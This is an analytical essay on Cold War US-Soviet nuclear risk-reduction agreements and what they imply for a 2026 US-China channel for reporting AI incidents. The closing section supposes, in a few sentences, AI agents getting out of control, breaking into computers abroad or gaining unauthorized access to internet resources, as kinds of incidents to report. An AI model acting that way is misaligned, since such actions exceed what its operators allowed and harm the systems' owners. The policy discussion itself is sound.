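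Changes in naval operations could have had a similar effect. Winkler writes that by 1980 the Soviet navy was concentrating on protecting its missile submarines in waters near home. If the fleets met half as often and behaved as before, the number of incidents would fall by half. The agreement's effect would show up in the number of incidents per encounter, which is much harder to measure.

Détente, the thaw in relations in the early 1970s, explains less of the improvement, because it was over by 1980 and Lehman was still describing improvement in 1983 and 1985. His account of particular practices that stopped after complaints is the best evidence that the agreement had an effect. Better relations or fewer meetings at sea would not explain why those practices ended when they did.

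The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not prevent a deliberate collision in 1988. On 12 February the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own, asserting the right of innocent passage, which allows ships to cross another country's coastal waters peacefully. Two Soviet warships bumped them. The 1972 agreement covers conduct on the high seas, so the Soviet government could argue that it did not apply. The collision came from a legal dispute that both governments had chosen to press with ships, not from a misunderstanding between captains. They settled much of that dispute in September 1989 with a joint statement on the rules of innocent passage.

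### Which differences in design matter

| Feature | Hotline | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Accident and alarm notices under the 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the occasion arises | In rare crises | Often, wherever the fleets meet | Rarely |
| What the duty is | To deliver messages, not to send them | To follow specific rules of conduct | To report events that "could create a risk" of war |
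| Who operates it | Heads of government | Ship captains, attachés and naval delegations | Mainly heads of government, for urgent messages |
| What follows a violation | No set procedure | A protest, then a yearly review | Consultations if both sides agree |
| Whether the other side can see compliance | It sees whether a reply comes | Usually, because its own crews are present | Often not, because an alarm can stay secret |

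The naval agreement probably has a stronger record partly because the two fleets encountered each other often. Officers could notice a pattern in the other side's behavior, complain about it and see whether it stopped. Governments had few such chances with nuclear accidents. A yearly meeting about false alarms would also have had little to discuss unless each side disclosed its own.

Visibility also matters because it makes retaliation possible. Soviet crews who harassed an American ship could expect similar treatment elsewhere. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which opposes a similar pact with China, stresses that the Soviet navy operated around the world. Each fleet both watched the other and was watched by it, so both gained from mutual restraint.

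Control by naval officers seems to have mattered, but the evidence is mixed. It kept small complaints away from heads of government and let Soviet officers treat Afghanistan as outside their responsibility. Yet in 1980 both the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the U.S. Navy's leaders considered postponing the review, which stayed on schedule only because a legal adviser argued against the delay.

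Like the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the 1988 agreement on missile launch notices sets clear duties, covers frequent events, relies on working-level staff and concerns actions the other side can see. Governments kept sending the notices even when relations were very bad. The 1988 agreement has no compulsory yearly review, so a review may help without being essential. The hotline shows that leaders will use a channel even when they have no duty to send messages, at least when they want something from each other.

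The comparison cannot go much further because five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and these four arrangements cover at most four of them. The features also tend to occur together, partly because of what each agreement is about. Negotiators could write precise rules for ships because both navies could see the ships and following the rules revealed few secrets. Neither side could readily see the other's false alarms, and reporting them risked revealing more, so better drafting alone could not have made the duty to report them comparable to the rules for ships.

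## Whether the agreements lulled the public or divided the allies

Some critics thought the agreements did more harm than good. They feared that an agreement that required no concessions from Moscow might persuade Americans that the danger was passing, and so weaken support for the forces that deterred a Soviet attack. It might also make allies suspect that the superpowers were settling matters without consulting them, and give Soviet officials a new channel for deception or spying.

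Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, gave the best-known version of the argument that agreements lulled the public. Arms Control Wonk's *The Lulling Effect of Arms Control* (2009) quotes him as saying that democracies will not make sacrifices for their security "in the absence of a sense of danger". He thought every appearance of cooperation with the Soviets reduced that sense. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* traces the remark to *Newsweek* in February 1983. The argument is strong because the effect would be one-sided. Soviet leaders did not need voters' consent to buy missiles, so even an agreement that bound both sides equally could leave the United States weaker.

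Perle was talking about arms control in general, but some critics used the term broadly, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* counts communications links and notices of exercises as arms control. By Perle's logic, these measures might even be the worst kind, since they show the public two governments cooperating without removing any Soviet missiles. But an agreement can only lull people who have heard of it, and few of these agreements besides the hotline were well known.

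### Objections to the hotline and the centers

The hotline had popular support before officials backed it. In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, published an open letter asking Eisenhower and Khrushchev to set up a direct line, and thousands of readers wrote in to support him. According to Thacher, State Department officials feared that the president would talk to the Soviet leader behind their backs, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks, and the John Birch Society, a far-right anticommunist group, ran a letter-writing campaign against the hotline.

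In their 1964 platform, Republicans also accused the Democratic administration of alienating allies by opening a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend". Any lasting offense must have been slight, because Britain signed an agreement for its own line to Moscow in August 1967 and France also acquired one.

Some officials in the Reagan administration resisted joint crisis centers. In April 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sent Congress a report proposing a fax link for the hotline, a direct link between the two militaries, and faster data links between each government and its embassy in the other's capital. He did not recommend a jointly staffed center. The Soviets accepted the fax link in 1984 but would not discuss the other two proposals.

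Thacher reports a secondhand suggestion that Soviet leaders did not want to seem to be easing tensions in 1983, when the United States was deploying new missiles in Europe. If so, they were not using such links to lull the West. They had more to gain from Western fear that year, because frightened voters might have stopped the deployment. However, Thacher also gives another possible reason, that Moscow disliked direct contact between the two militaries.

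Perle himself helped lead the American side in the 1987 talks on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. He may have considered the centers harmless or wanted to make sure they were.

### What happened to defense spending and opinion

The lulling argument is that agreements make people feel safer, and that people who feel safer become less willing to pay for defense. The first claim is doubtful, but there is good evidence for the second, since changes in public opinion predicted much of the yearly change in American defense spending from the mid-1960s through the 1980s.

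The decline in U.S. defense spending slowed after the Accidents Measures Agreement was signed in 1971, whereas one would expect it to speed up if the agreements had lulled the country. According to the federal government's historical budget tables, defense took about 9% of national output in 1968, 7% in 1971 and 4.5% in 1979. Its share fell by about two points in the three years up to the agreement and by about two and a half in the next eight. The "decade of inadequate defense spending" before Reagan that Heritage Foundation's *The Reagan Defense Budget* complains of therefore supports the critics less than it first seems to.

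Gallup regularly asked Americans whether the government was spending too much or too little on defense. These results are rounded to the nearest five points:

| Year | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 50% | 10% |
| 1974 | 45% | 10% |
| 1976 | 35% | 20% |
| 1977 | 25% | 25% |
| 1981 | 15% | 50% |

Opposition to defense spending was already high in 1969, before any of the agreements of the 1970s. It had barely changed by 1974, after the 1971 and 1973 agreements and the first SALT accords, and then it fell sharply. The polls give no sign that the agreements made Americans more complacent, though they cannot rule out that support for defense would have recovered sooner without the agreements.

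Other causes explain the low point better. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist, points to the reaction against foreign intervention after Vietnam and to inflation and a weak economy at home. Eric Edelman, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in 2021 for CSBA, a defense research group, that Nixon pursued the SALT accords largely because Vietnam was draining American resources and attention. If so, critics who blame arms control for tight budgets have cause and effect reversed.

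The effect of the smaller agreements is even harder to isolate. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first SALT accords eight months after the Accidents Measures Agreement and thirteen months before the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement, so any reassurance people felt in those years could have come from détente as a whole. The SALT accords were also much better known. If they did not noticeably reduce support for defense, a procedure for reporting accidents is unlikely to have done so.

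In *Superpower Arms Control*, which includes Sean Lynn-Jones's chapter "Lulling and Stimulating Effects of Arms Control", Carnesale and Haass (1987) tested the claim that agreements lull the public against the history of past agreements. On whether agreements lull the United States into spending less, *Foreign Affairs* summed up the book's evidence as "quite the contrary". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which existed to promote such agreements, had commissioned the work, but the polls also fail to show a lulling effect. It is harder to tell whether agreements raised spending, because defense budgets can grow after a treaty for unrelated reasons.

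### How agreements can lead to more weapons

The stimulating effect comes from the bargaining needed to get a treaty approved. A president needs two-thirds of the Senate, and senators listen to the military chiefs. If the chiefs or a group of senators think a treaty is risky, they can demand new weapons in return for their support. The president may then get both the treaty and a larger arsenal.

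After the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and tested at a higher rate than before, according to *Meaningful Arms Control* (Scoville, 1977). Kennedy had to allow extensive underground testing to win wide support for the treaty. Scoville concluded that the treaty had done more for the environment than for arms control.

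The pattern recurred with SALT. In June 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that he could support the new accords only if it also funded new strategic weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Carter approved the large MX missile in June 1979, days before he signed SALT II. American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) describes his growing difficulty getting the treaty ratified that year. The treaty also gave opponents something to organize against. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, the Committee on the Present Danger led the opposition to Carter's arms control efforts, and by November 1981 thirty-two of its members, including Reagan, were in the new administration.

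In 1976 Carter talked of cutting defense by $7 billion a year. The New York Review of Books observed that by 1980 he was promising an increase every year. The Iranian hostage crisis and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also pushed him toward higher spending, so his need to win support for SALT II cannot account for all of the change. The public mood had begun to change before either event. In the spring of 1979, Walker's *The Myths of Defense* already described renewed concern about defense after the "doldrums of the post-Vietnam era".

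Supporters and skeptics of arms control largely agree that this bargaining happened. In *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* (1990), Bunn defended negotiated agreements but conceded that arms control "often justifies new weapons as bargaining chips". Edelman, who is more skeptical, writes that the process often gave officials on both sides a rationale for weapons they wanted for other reasons. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) finds that the Reagan administration used the ideas of arms control to make new weapons look legitimate. Cameron adds that improving American weapons during negotiations reassured allies as well as critics at home.

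But if officials already wanted the weapons, the treaty may have changed only the argument for buying them. Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* criticizes people who start from a successful negotiation and look back for earlier spending that might explain it. Starting from a new missile and looking back for a treaty would be the same mistake. Promised weapons also did not always arrive. Carter canceled the B-1 in 1977, which supports the complaint in Trachtenberg's *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021) that the United States often failed to modernize under its treaties while Moscow built up its arsenal.

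The notification agreements had no comparable effect on weapons programs. Presidents put them into force without a Senate vote, and because the agreements did not limit weapons, the chiefs had nothing to demand compensation for.

### How NATO governments received the 1973 agreement

The Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement best supports the charge that the agreements divided the allies. West Germany was especially worried because it would be the main battlefield in a European war and had no nuclear weapons of its own. Its officials wanted to know whether the United States would now have to consult Moscow before defending an ally under attack.

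Kissinger replied on 25 June 1973 that Article VI did not affect obligations to allies. He described the duty to consult as a restraint on diplomacy and "not a guide to action" once war had broken out. His reply did not settle the matter in Bonn. Kleiman reports that Foreign Minister Walter Scheel made a surprise visit to Washington on 11 July, and that Defense Minister Georg Leber raised the issue there again within a week.

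Leber came home with assurances that the agreement would become invalid the moment the East attacked a NATO member, and that the allies would still treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The second assurance follows fairly directly from Article VI. The first goes further than the text, which has no clause ending the agreement if war breaks out, so West Germany was relying on an American promise about how Washington would read the agreement.

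The Bonn newspaper *General-Anzeiger* still doubted that the promise would hold. It asked whether the United States, after a conventional attack in Europe, would try talking to Moscow before risking a worldwide nuclear war. Some Americans answered that the agreement only put existing practice into writing, since the two powers had consulted over the hotline in 1967. Kleiman thought this missed the point, because the allies could accept private talks about the Middle East, but similar talks about Berlin would decide their own future without them.

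Article V did not help much. It permits each side to tell its allies about the consultations, and the White House claimed this meant there would be no secret talks between the two powers. But the article does not require either side to inform its allies, and an ally that learns of talks secondhand has still been left out of them. Kissinger had similarly argued in 1961 that separate Western talks with Khrushchev were breeding distrust within the alliance.

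The secrecy of the negotiations made matters worse. Washington had sworn Chancellor Brandt to secrecy, and he took this so literally that he did not tell his foreign and defense ministers and commented on the draft without their advice. Three months after the signing, his advisers were still protesting and blamed Nixon and Kissinger more than Brandt.

The October war partly tested the allies' fears. The duty to consult Moscow did not delay the American nuclear alert, but Washington also called the alert without consulting the allies. In November the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, complained that the superpowers had treated Europe as a "nonperson". By then the June agreement was one of several grievances, along with the alert, the American airlift to Israel and the oil embargo.

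The allies demanded reassurance, but there is little sign that any of them changed policy because of the agreement. West Germany continued to rely on the American guarantee and to pursue its own détente with the East. In June 1974 the NATO governments issued a declaration in Ottawa that reaffirmed the American commitment to Europe and recognized the value of British and French nuclear forces. Kissinger had proposed a new Atlantic declaration in April 1973, two months before the agreement was signed, so the agreement did not prompt the idea. He also warned that month that the West could no longer rely almost entirely on massive nuclear retaliation, which gave the Europeans reason to doubt the American guarantee even without the agreement.

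### How China received it

Chinese leaders disliked the agreement too. Premier Zhou Enlai told a party congress in August 1973 that the two superpowers colluded as well as competed. Chinese officials routinely said this, so the speech does not show how much this particular agreement alarmed him.

According to Chinese party histories, the agreement also affected politics inside Beijing. After the summit, the foreign ministry circulated an analysis describing growing American and Soviet domination of the world. In July, Mao Zedong rejected this view and rebuked the ministry, which hurt Zhou because he oversaw it. Mao seems to have considered the rivalry between Washington and Moscow more important than their cooperation. He was also looking for ways to weaken Zhou, so his criticism may have had little to do with the analysis itself.

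China did not break with Washington. The liaison offices the two countries had opened that spring stayed open, and Zhou received Kissinger again in November. Declassified American records show that during that visit Kissinger secretly offered China a hotline that could carry warning of a Soviet attack. China never accepted. Relations then stalled, but Taiwan, Watergate and the power struggle around Mao explain this better than the June agreement does.

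### Deception and spying

A government can use negotiations to deceive its rival. One example, from a talk published by the Hudson Institute, is Athens, which prolonged negotiations with Sparta over banning city walls while it rebuilt its own. This tactic works only if the rival holds back in the meantime. The notification agreements gave Moscow little chance to use it, since the United States did not have to delay or give up any weapons while it negotiated them.

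A false message was a more realistic danger. The clearest known example is Brezhnev's reply to Carter about Afghanistan in December 1979. Brezhnev claimed that Soviet troops had gone in at the Afghan government's request, although two days earlier they had killed its president, Hafizullah Amin. Carter said on television that the explanation was false. Johnson's 1967 hotline message about the *Liberty* was also misleading, because it understated the American pilots' original orders.

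Critics feared most that a country would use a false reassurance to cover a surprise attack on the country receiving it. Neither message did this, and no such attack took place during the Cold War. Smaller lies may remain hidden because the public record of hotline messages is incomplete. Brezhnev's message at least suggests that leaders do not automatically believe a statement sent through a special channel.

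Engineers and negotiators dealt with the risk of spying mainly through design. Neither government wanted to show the other its best cipher machines or reveal what it knew about the other's equipment, so they did not consider the latest devices for the hotline. Instead, they encrypted messages with random key tapes, each used only once, which exposed no secret machinery. For the upgrade agreed in 1984, the United States supplied all the fax equipment and ordinary IBM personal computers. A jointly staffed crisis center would have been harder to protect, because officers from both countries would have worked side by side every day. Under the 1987 agreement, each government staffed its own center and saw only the messages the other sent.

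### Complacency about accidents

An agreement could make people feel safe from a Soviet attack without making them feel safe from an accidental war, or the reverse. Polls on defense spending measure only the first belief. A voter in 1981 could want more missiles and still assume that the hotline would keep any accident from starting a war.

The public does not seem to have been calm about nuclear war in general. The agreements of 1963, 1971 and 1973 were all in force in June 1982, when hundreds of thousands of people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Wittner argues that such pressure pushed American officials toward disarmament. But the protesters were mainly afraid of the arms race and of their leaders' intentions, so the protest is weak evidence of what people thought would happen if a warning computer failed.

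Some officials were complacent about accidents, as Marshall Shulman complained after the false alarm of November 1979. But he did not blame the 1971 agreement. American officials seem to have trusted their own checks, which had worked each time, and they would probably have been about as complacent without the agreement.

Better evidence comes from people who overestimated what the agreements required. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that governments oversell arms control to the public and to unwary officials. Thacher, an Army signals colonel, had studied these systems, yet his 1990 paper said that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had the mission of monitoring nuclear incidents such as Chernobyl. The 1987 agreement gave them no such duty. His mistake does not show how common the belief was, but a member of Congress who shared it would have had less reason to ask for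 a real duty to report accidents.

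## How officials and scholars have judged the agreements

Experts often disagree about these agreements because they ask different questions. Some ask whether a message could stop a war that began with a faulty radar, and others whether a signed agreement could restrain a leader who makes nuclear threats on purpose. Others focus mainly on whether the agreements helped arms treaties work or improved relations between Washington and Moscow.

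Nuclear risk can be inadvertent, as when a radar is faulty, or deliberate, as when a government knowingly creates danger, usually to frighten its rival into giving way. Heather Williams, who directs a program on nuclear issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used this distinction in *What we got wrong about nuclear risk reduction*, published in The Hill three months after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. She argued that governments had built their risk-reduction tools almost entirely for inadvertent risk, and that Vladimir Putin was creating deliberate risk.

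### Kissinger and Garthoff on the 1973 agreement

Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement, gave one of the harshest verdicts on it. In his 1982 memoir *Years of Upheaval*, he wrote that it had "achieved little that was positive", though he had spoken better of it to reporters in June 1973. He knew the negotiations better than almost anyone, but he also had a reputation to protect. Détente had become unpopular by 1982, and dismissing the agreement put some distance between him and that policy.

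His verdict also depends on what he was trying to achieve. If he mainly wanted to protect NATO from the Soviet ban on nuclear use, an agreement that did very little was close to a success.

Raymond Garthoff, a former member of the American SALT delegation, argued in his history *Détente and Confrontation* that the two governments never shared one idea of détente. American leaders hoped to draw a rising Soviet Union into accepting limits, while Soviet leaders expected the United States to adjust to having an equal. On this account, a promise to consult was bound to disappoint Soviet leaders because American leaders did not intend to share decisions. Garthoff had his own reasons to criticize Kissinger, whose private talks with Dobrynin had bypassed the SALT delegation.

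The two accounts are compatible, since Garthoff's argument helps explain the poor result Kissinger describes. The October 1973 crisis supports both, because Kissinger refused the joint action that Brezhnev thought the two powers had agreed on. Kissinger's low opinion of the agreement therefore partly reflects how he chose to use it.

Sokov and colleagues see more value in the agreement because they view it as part of a bargain. In their view, Soviet leaders wanted general principles before practical arrangements, so the United States accepted vague principles in the 1970s to get more concrete measures. They recommend trying the same combination with Russia and China today.

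Nixon's taped remark that the agreement was for the sake of something else like SALT supports the idea of a trade. But the order of events weakens the stronger claim that Moscow had to have its principles first. Washington refused the Soviet clause on joint action against third countries in 1970 but still got the Accidents Measures Agreement the next year. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also came before the 1973 text. Sokov and colleagues concede that the agreed rules of conduct failed to prevent conflicts in places such as Angola and the Horn of Africa, which helped end détente.

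### Blechman before and after the centers opened

Barry Blechman helped design the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and later criticized them. He and Michael Krepon belonged to the working group led by Senators Nunn and Warner. In their study *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Blechman and Krepon (1986) argued for the idea on the grounds that neither superpower had an institution dedicated to finding ways to reduce nuclear risks, so more pressing business kept displacing useful precautions.

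Blechman and Krepon wanted the centers to do much more than relay messages. The two countries' foreign and defense ministers would meet every year to set the centers' agenda. The staffs would exchange information, could host the yearly review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and might eventually plan together for nuclear threats from terrorists. After an event such as the destruction of a nuclear reactor, technical experts in the two capitals could talk directly while national leaders used the hotline and ordinary diplomacy. But Blechman and Krepon thought it unwise to use the centers to settle the substance of a dispute.

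They also admitted that the centers might give Moscow new opportunities to spread false information, gather intelligence and send confusing signals, and might complicate American relations with other countries. They answered that all these risks already existed in Soviet-American relations and that skilled officials could manage them. They openly counted reassuring the public among the benefits, so for them political signaling was one reason to build the centers.

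Blechman published "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk", an article about the centers, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1988, the month they opened. Mitchell Reiss wrote about them in 1989 in "Crisis Management Mechanisms: How Much Is Enough?", in the journal *Arms Control*. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite both men for the suspicion that the Reagan administration had narrowed the senators' plan in order to limit Congress's influence on the negotiations.

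Blechman was judging what had become of his own proposal and may have been disappointed, but the plan had shrunk. The yearly meetings in the 1987 agreement are only between representatives of the centers, to discuss how the centers are working. The agreement doesn't provide for ministers to set an agenda or for staffs to plan for terrorism.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov reply that the core of the plan survived. They note that Blechman and Krepon themselves had expected most of the centers' activities to be technical and to take place before a crisis. They also quote a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report, according to which the centers "might function more effectively for crisis avoidance" than for managing a crisis. According to CIA reports, American negotiators had proposed more roles for the centers, including notices of military exercises, which does not fit well with a plot to keep them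 small.

This reply is persuasive about the administration's motives but less so about the result. Most of the activities may have survived, but the agreement lost the joint preparation that would have helped officials decide what to send in an emergency and how to interpret what they received. If nuclear risk is concentrated in a few very dangerous weeks, as Martin Hellman estimates, that preparation could have reduced risk more than thousands of routine notices, even if it took up little time.

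### What defenders claim for the centers

In a May 1987 statement, before the centers existed, the Reagan administration welcomed the draft agreement as a practical measure that "will reduce the risk of conflict", especially a nuclear conflict resulting from accident, misinterpretation or miscalculation (Reagan Library, 1987). The White House used almost the same terms sixteen months later, on the anniversary of the signing, when *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater* (Fitzwater, 1988) called the agreement "a practical step forward".

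By then the centers had been working for less than six months, and the administration's description of them had hardly changed. Both times it was praising its own work and describing what the centers were for, with little evidence of what they had achieved.

Newspapers were more restrained. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* reported that both sides hoped the agreement would lead to more significant treaties. In a presidential statement archived by the American Presidency Project, the administration predicted that the centers "could play a key role" in exchanging the information needed to verify later arms agreements, as they soon did under the INF Treaty.

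The INF Treaty helped the centers at least as much as they helped the treaty. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported in December that talks on setting up the centers had been slow until it became clear that the treaty would need them. Officials in Washington did not agree until late November that the State Department would host the American center. Senator Warner said that the idea began to produce results only when Reagan and the Soviets were ready to "come off their hard rhetoric and start negotiating". Warner had helped devise the plan and had every reason to credit it with improving relations, so his statement is good evidence that the improvement came first.

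Gottemoeller and Zhukov make the fullest recent case for the centers, though they concede that there is little public evidence of causation and ask whether transparency and predictability necessarily make both sides safer. Their main evidence is a contrast between the American message of 11 September 2001 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Both episodes came after the Cold War, and neither is strong evidence that the centers prevented a dangerous misunderstanding.

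They also have a stake in the subject. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, which generated a large part of the centers' traffic. The director of the American center gave the two authors their figures and several interviews. They recommend similar centers for Britain, France and China. Their closeness to the centers helps them describe how the system works but makes them less independent in judging how much danger it removes.

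Sokov and colleagues reach a similar judgment for the Cold War as a whole. They consider launch notices and communication links together "reasonably adequate" for the danger that most worried both governments, that one side might mistake some event for the start of a large nuclear attack. They interviewed senior American, British and Russian officials, and the Swiss and German foreign ministries paid for the study. Their judgment is mainly about whether the tools suited the danger. It is much harder to show that officials used the tools when it mattered, and there is no sign that they did during the false alarms from 1979 to 1983.

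Sokov and colleagues add that such measures are easier to negotiate than limits on weapons because armed forces hardly have to change what they do. Skeptics would say the measures achieve so little for the same reason. But an easily negotiated agreement can still give a government information it lacks when it needs it, for example through a launch notice.

### When a government raises the risk on purpose

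In January 2022 Russia joined the United States, China, Britain and France in declaring that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The following month it invaded Ukraine, and Putin began making nuclear threats. Williams concluded that measures based on openness and shared norms should not be expected to restrain a leader willing to defy those norms. She called for stronger deterrence and a wider set of tools, but wanted to keep the existing ones. She still thought misperception or an accident could widen the war in Ukraine.

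Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept much of this. They write that the centers gave Washington no way to handle Russia's deliberate threats because they were not designed for that. This reply is fair for the centers and for launch notices. Williams writes that risk reduction "failed to prevent the crisis in Ukraine", but a message service could never have prevented it.

The reply that the agreements were meant only to prevent accidents does not work for the 1973 agreement, because its Article II dealt with deliberate threats. The crisis that October was therefore a fair test, and the agreement did badly. The reply also limits what officials can claim for the other agreements, since a government that promises its voters protection from nuclear war in general cannot fairly say later that it meant only accidents.

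The two kinds of risk are hard to separate in practice. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a nuclear threat can frighten an opponent even if nobody would deliberately carry it out, because the crisis might get out of control. A government that raises the risk on purpose therefore relies partly on the chance of an inadvertent war.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how this can happen. Wan recalls in *Wither Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that American ships used depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and the Soviet crews did not fully understand the signals. American officials applied the pressure deliberately, but they did not mean to make a submarine captain think about firing a nuclear weapon.

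A channel for preventing misunderstandings could be more useful during a campaign of threats than in calm times, even if it works less well. Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis makes inadvertent war ten times as likely in any given week, and that the channel cuts that risk by only a fifth of the usual percentage. It would still remove twice as much risk per week as in calm times. But it would be useless if the government making the threats refused to use it.

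That government may well refuse. Sokov and colleagues note that some risk-reduction measures could take away options for nuclear blackmail, so a government that depends on threats has a reason to avoid these measures. They report almost the opposite objection from China, which has called American proposals for "guardrails" "conflict enablers" because it thinks they would make it safer for the United States to act aggressively. The Cold War record offers little support for this fear. Soviet leaders sent threats over the hotline and through their ambassador, but there is no sign that having a channel made them bolder.

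The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a danger. When Russia moved nuclear weapons to Belarus in 2023, Putin called it deterrence and pointed to American weapons in Europe, while Western governments called it an escalation. Wan uses the case to argue that governments judge risk differently and that some will accept more of it, or even want it. Notifying NATO of what Russia had moved and when could not settle whether the move was defensive, because both sides already knew the main facts.

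### Where the judgments really conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because officials and scholars are answering different questions. Williams and the defenders of the centers agree that message channels do not restrain a leader who makes threats on purpose. Blechman's complaint that the centers did too little about a major risk is compatible with the view that they helped arms treaties work. The remaining conflicts are narrower, and some are about the facts.

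Scholars disagree about how dangerous the Norwegian rocket incident was. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call it perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far, while Sokov and colleagues write that Russian officers resolved the alarm quickly within their own system and did not need to contact the United States. Both papers present the incident as proof that the Cold War measures were still relevant. But the account by Sokov and colleagues supports advance notice, which might have prevented the alarm, more than it supports a hotline.

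Another disagreement is over what would have happened if Washington had sent a political message through the centers in 2022, when the Russian defense ministry was refusing American calls. Sokov and colleagues have "little doubt" that Moscow would have ignored that message too. Gottemoeller and Zhukov stress that the channel stayed open and that an unusual message would quickly get attention in the receiving government. Both views could be right, since Russian officers were still receiving and translating messages and someone would probably have read it, but nothing obliged the ministry to answer.

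The broadest disagreement is over whether modest agreements lead to better ones or raise false hopes. Blechman and Krepon predicted that the centers would protect cooperation on nuclear risks from the ups and downs of Soviet-American relations. They were only partly right. Launch notices continued through the breakdown in relations after 2022, but Russia stopped sending its New START notices. Diplomats were recommending Europe's Cold War measures to other regions when Marie-France Desjardins published *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* in 1996. She argued that enthusiasts underestimated the obstacles to agreeing on such measures and overstated what the process could achieve.

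Wan reports that in 2007 India and Pakistan promised to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, much as the superpowers had in 1971, and to use their existing hotlines. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, so the 2007 promise probably did not apply. According to Sokov and colleagues, India did not call Pakistan on the hotlines, although they were available for any emergency.

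## What the record implies for agreements to report AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting artificial intelligence (AI) incidents to each other. They now have to decide which events count, who must report them, and how soon, much as the drafters of the 1971 agreement did. Their answers may differ, because private companies run many of the most advanced AI systems and may take weeks to discover that one of their systems has broken into a computer abroad.

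### The channel announced in September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the channel during Xi's state visit to Washington, and the White House announced it on 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), they had already agreed in May to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the new dialogue would meet by November.

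*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical key sentences from the two governments. The White House wrote that the countries would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government wrote "AI incidents", although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is probably harmless because Trump uses SI for the whole technology, but someone could later argue that the failure of an ordinary AI system is not an "SI incident".

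Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about cyberattacks by non-state groups and about AI agents that get out of control, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer or online with little supervision. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents and said the wider dialogue was intended to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

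A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. The public commitment is therefore less detailed than the 1963 hotline agreement, which at least specified a route for messages and a duty to deliver them.

Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) understood the White House to be referring to the leaders' next meeting, which they held in Shenzhen on 19 November. At that meeting, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese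 account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

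UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that the two governments had scheduled a separate session for 27 November, after a first round in September led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. By early December, no confirmation had emerged that the session took place, and neither government is known to have opened the incident channel. UDN also reported that the two sides had agreed only to meet in the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December.

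According to UDN, officials are preparing the talks within the two countries' trade negotiations. This gives the dialogue senior sponsors, but a trade dispute could interrupt it. The arrangement may suit Beijing if it mainly wants steadier relations. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that in earlier AI talks China seemed to treat the dialogue as a pillar of the wider relationship, as it had with climate talks, while American officials treated it as a way to manage risk. A government that values the relationship most gets much of what it wants from meeting, so it has less reason to quickly settle practical details such as who staffs a hotline at night.

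### What experts propose

Several specialists have suggested rules that resemble parts of the Cold War agreements. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consulting firm, suggests that the planned channel could be used when an AI agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Such a channel would resemble the risk reduction centers of 1987, but with a duty to report accidents, which those centers never had.

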